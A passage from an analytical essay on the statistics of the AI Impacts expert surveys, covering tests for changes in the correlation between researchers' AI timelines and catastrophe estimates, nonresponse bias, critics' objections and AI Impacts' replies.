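f(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

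If the true correlations are equal, z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Suppose the 2022 data gave a correlation of −0.18 from 559 people and the 2023 data gave −0.10 from 1,714. The transformed values are −0.182 and −0.100, and the standard error is 0.049, so z is −1.67. The link looks almost twice as strong in 2022, but z is within the 95% range, so the difference could be due to chance.

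The table shows how far apart two coefficients near zero must be before the test can rule out chance.

| Waves | Pairs of answers | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2022 | 352 and 559 (the most possible) | 0.13 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 559 and 1,714 (the most possible) | 0.10 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 345 (estimated) and 1,714 | 0.12 |
| 2023 and 2024 | 1,714 and 975 (estimated) | 0.08 |

Even with the larger 2022 sample, the link would need a true change of about 0.14 between 2022 and 2023 for an analyst to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If respondents thought time mattered as much as elifland did, the entire link would be slightly smaller than that, at about −0.13. A link of that size could therefore have been absent in 2022 and present in 2023, and the test might still have missed the change.

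The same coefficient can be significant in one wave and not in the other because the waves differ in size. If both waves gave exactly −0.06, the coefficient would be significant with the 1,714 people in the 2023 wave but not with the 559 in the earlier one. Checking only whether each coefficient is significant would then lead to the false conclusion that a link emerged in 2023.

With all four waves there are six pairs to compare, which makes a false alarm more likely. It's better to test the coefficients together:

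Q = Σ(nᵢ − 3)(f(rᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the average of the transformed coefficients, weighted by nᵢ − 3. If all four waves have the same true correlation, Q exceeds 7.8 only about 5% of the time. If the coefficients were −0.05, −0.15, −0.08 and −0.10, from 352, 559, 1,714 and 975 people, Q would be about 2.9, so a single correlation of around −0.09 could explain all four results.

A difference in correlation between waves can pass the test even if people still connect timelines and danger in the same way, because the correlation also depends on how widely timelines vary. For example, each extra year on a person's timeline might go with a catastrophe probability 0.1 percentage points lower in every wave. If timelines have a standard deviation of 30 years and probabilities one of 20 points, the correlation is −0.15. If the standard deviation of timelines later falls to 20 years, the correlation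 shrinks to about −0.10. This could well have happened in ESPAI, since the combined forecast fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024, and shorter forecasts usually have a narrower spread. Reporting the change in catastrophe probability per extra year of timeline alongside the correlation would show whether it did.

### Following the same people

If the same people answered in two waves, changes in the mix of respondents wouldn't matter. AI Impacts tried to arrange this in 2022 by inviting earlier participants back. For the later waves, it describes no attempt to match respondents across waves and says only that some people presumably remember taking an earlier survey.

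The number who answered in both 2023 and 2024 is probably small. Suppose 40% of the people invited in 2024 had also received an invitation in 2023, and that replying once made no difference to whether they replied again. About 15% of them would have answered the first time and 10% the second, which gives

19,874 × 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.10 ≈ 119 people

If about 62% of respondents have a usable HLMI date in each wave, only about 45 people would have one in both, and the margin of error around zero would be about 0.30. People who reply once are probably more likely to reply again, so the true number could be much higher. AI Impacts writes to each researcher individually and may be able to match the replies, but an outsider with only the anonymized answers could not.

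### Researchers who decline

Most people who receive an invitation don't reply, and some have told reporters why. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the 2023 questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thinks almost any answer to these could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully.

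If Dietterich is right that the questions push people toward worry, the published averages are too high, but the correlation between timelines and catastrophe probability may still be accurate. Adding five points to everyone's catastrophe probability raises the average by five points but doesn't change the correlation, because each person stays the same distance from the average. The push would affect the correlation only if it were stronger for some people than for others. For example, if people who forecast late dates had thought less about the danger and were easier to sway, their risk estimates would rise more than those of people who forecast early dates, which would hide a link between early dates and high risk.

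Only the risk question on long-run impact relies on the assumption Dietterich objects to. The assumption helps in measuring a link between timelines and catastrophe probability, as it did with Ruth and Karl, but respondents who find it absurd may not take the question seriously. These respondents probably give late dates, so late forecasters' answers may be less reliable.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, or what the imagined AI could do and when. If respondents fill in these details differently, their answers vary partly because they are picturing different events, which would usually weaken any correlation with timelines.

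Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't reply to the survey because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that this skews the respondents toward junior people, and Grace and colleagues did find that highly cited researchers replied less often. Mitchell also objects that the survey leaves out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have different views on timelines and risk.

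### What missing sceptics could do to the link

Refusals weaken the measured link between early HLMI dates and high risk if the people who refuse expect HLMI late and think the danger is small. Refusals strengthen it if those people expect HLMI soon but regard talk of extinction as hype.

The share of non-respondents who refuse because of their opinions is very uncertain. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only twelve used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI. This is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 2% to 48% of non-respondents. AI Impacts suggests the share might be about 10%, though it thinks even that unlikely.

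Suppose it is 10%, and that everyone else who didn't reply resembles the respondents. With the 2023 response rate of 15%, the refusers make up about 8.5% of everyone invited. Suppose also that respondents have a correlation of −0.10 between timeline and extinction answer, with standard deviations of 20 years and 23 points. Their covariance is then −46, and adding the refusers changes it as follows:

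covariance for everyone = −46 + 0.078 × (gap in timelines) × (gap in risk)

The 0.078 is 0.085 × 0.915. Each gap is the refusers' average minus the respondents' average. If refusers would give timelines 20 years longer and risks 10 percentage points lower, the covariance becomes about −62. After allowing for the slightly wider spread of answers, the correlation among everyone invited is −0.13, so the survey understates the link. If refusers would give timelines 10 years shorter and risks 10 percentage points lower, the correlation is −0.08, so the survey overstates the link.

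Both errors are small. If a third of those invited refused for such reasons, the same calculations would give errors of −0.17 and −0.05, which would matter. Refusals could also distort comparisons between waves if they have become more common as the survey has become better known. The response rate has halved since 2016, but that alone is weak evidence of growing hostility. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys suggesting that a response rate of around 10% is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. It also cites a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues that had a response rate of 4%.

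### AI Impacts' reply

Replying to critics, Grace told Scientific American that it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In response to the charge that AI Impacts' funding from the effective altruism movement biases its work, she pointed out that she has written at length about arguments against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct.

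AI Impacts keeps the invitation vague, and it has evidence that opinions about risk don't greatly affect who takes part. About 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any. Participants can see at most three pages before they have to give an answer, and only the third page mentions extinction. Of those who answer at least one question, 95% reach the end. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different combinations of affiliations and logos, which didn't systematically change the response rate, although she says it wasn't a careful experiment.

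AI Impacts checks how much dropouts could have affected its median by considering the worst case, in which the 5% who left early and the 5% of the rest who skipped the extinction question were the least worried people in the sample. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

AI Impacts found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to reply as invitees in general. This group gave earlier dates and a higher median probability of extinction, so a sample with the right share of them would probably have earlier dates and more worry. That bias is in the opposite direction from the one critics have in mind. Correcting it would barely change the link between timelines and catastrophe probability, because regional differences seem to account for a correlation of only about −0.03.

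AI Impacts' strongest argument against selection bias is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median extinction probability of 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part because of strong views on AI risk. Their answers are good evidence that activists didn't produce the overall 5% median, but they don't show that the link between timelines and catastrophe probability is free of bias.

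An analyst could check for the link again by calculating the correlation within this group alone. The group had 621 members in 2023, of whom about 380 should also have an HLMI date, so the margin of error around zero would be about 0.10. A clear link in this group would be hard to attribute to the participation of people with strong views about AI risk.

In 2022, the first invitations from AI Impacts brought response rates of 8% or 9%, and reminders raised the total to about 17%, so roughly half the respondents needed more than one email. People who reply only after several reminders may be more like those who never reply than early repliers are. If the data file records when each person answered, an analyst could compare the link between timelines and catastrophe probability in early and late repliers. With the 2023 sample split in half, the two coefficients would have to differ by about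 0.10 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.
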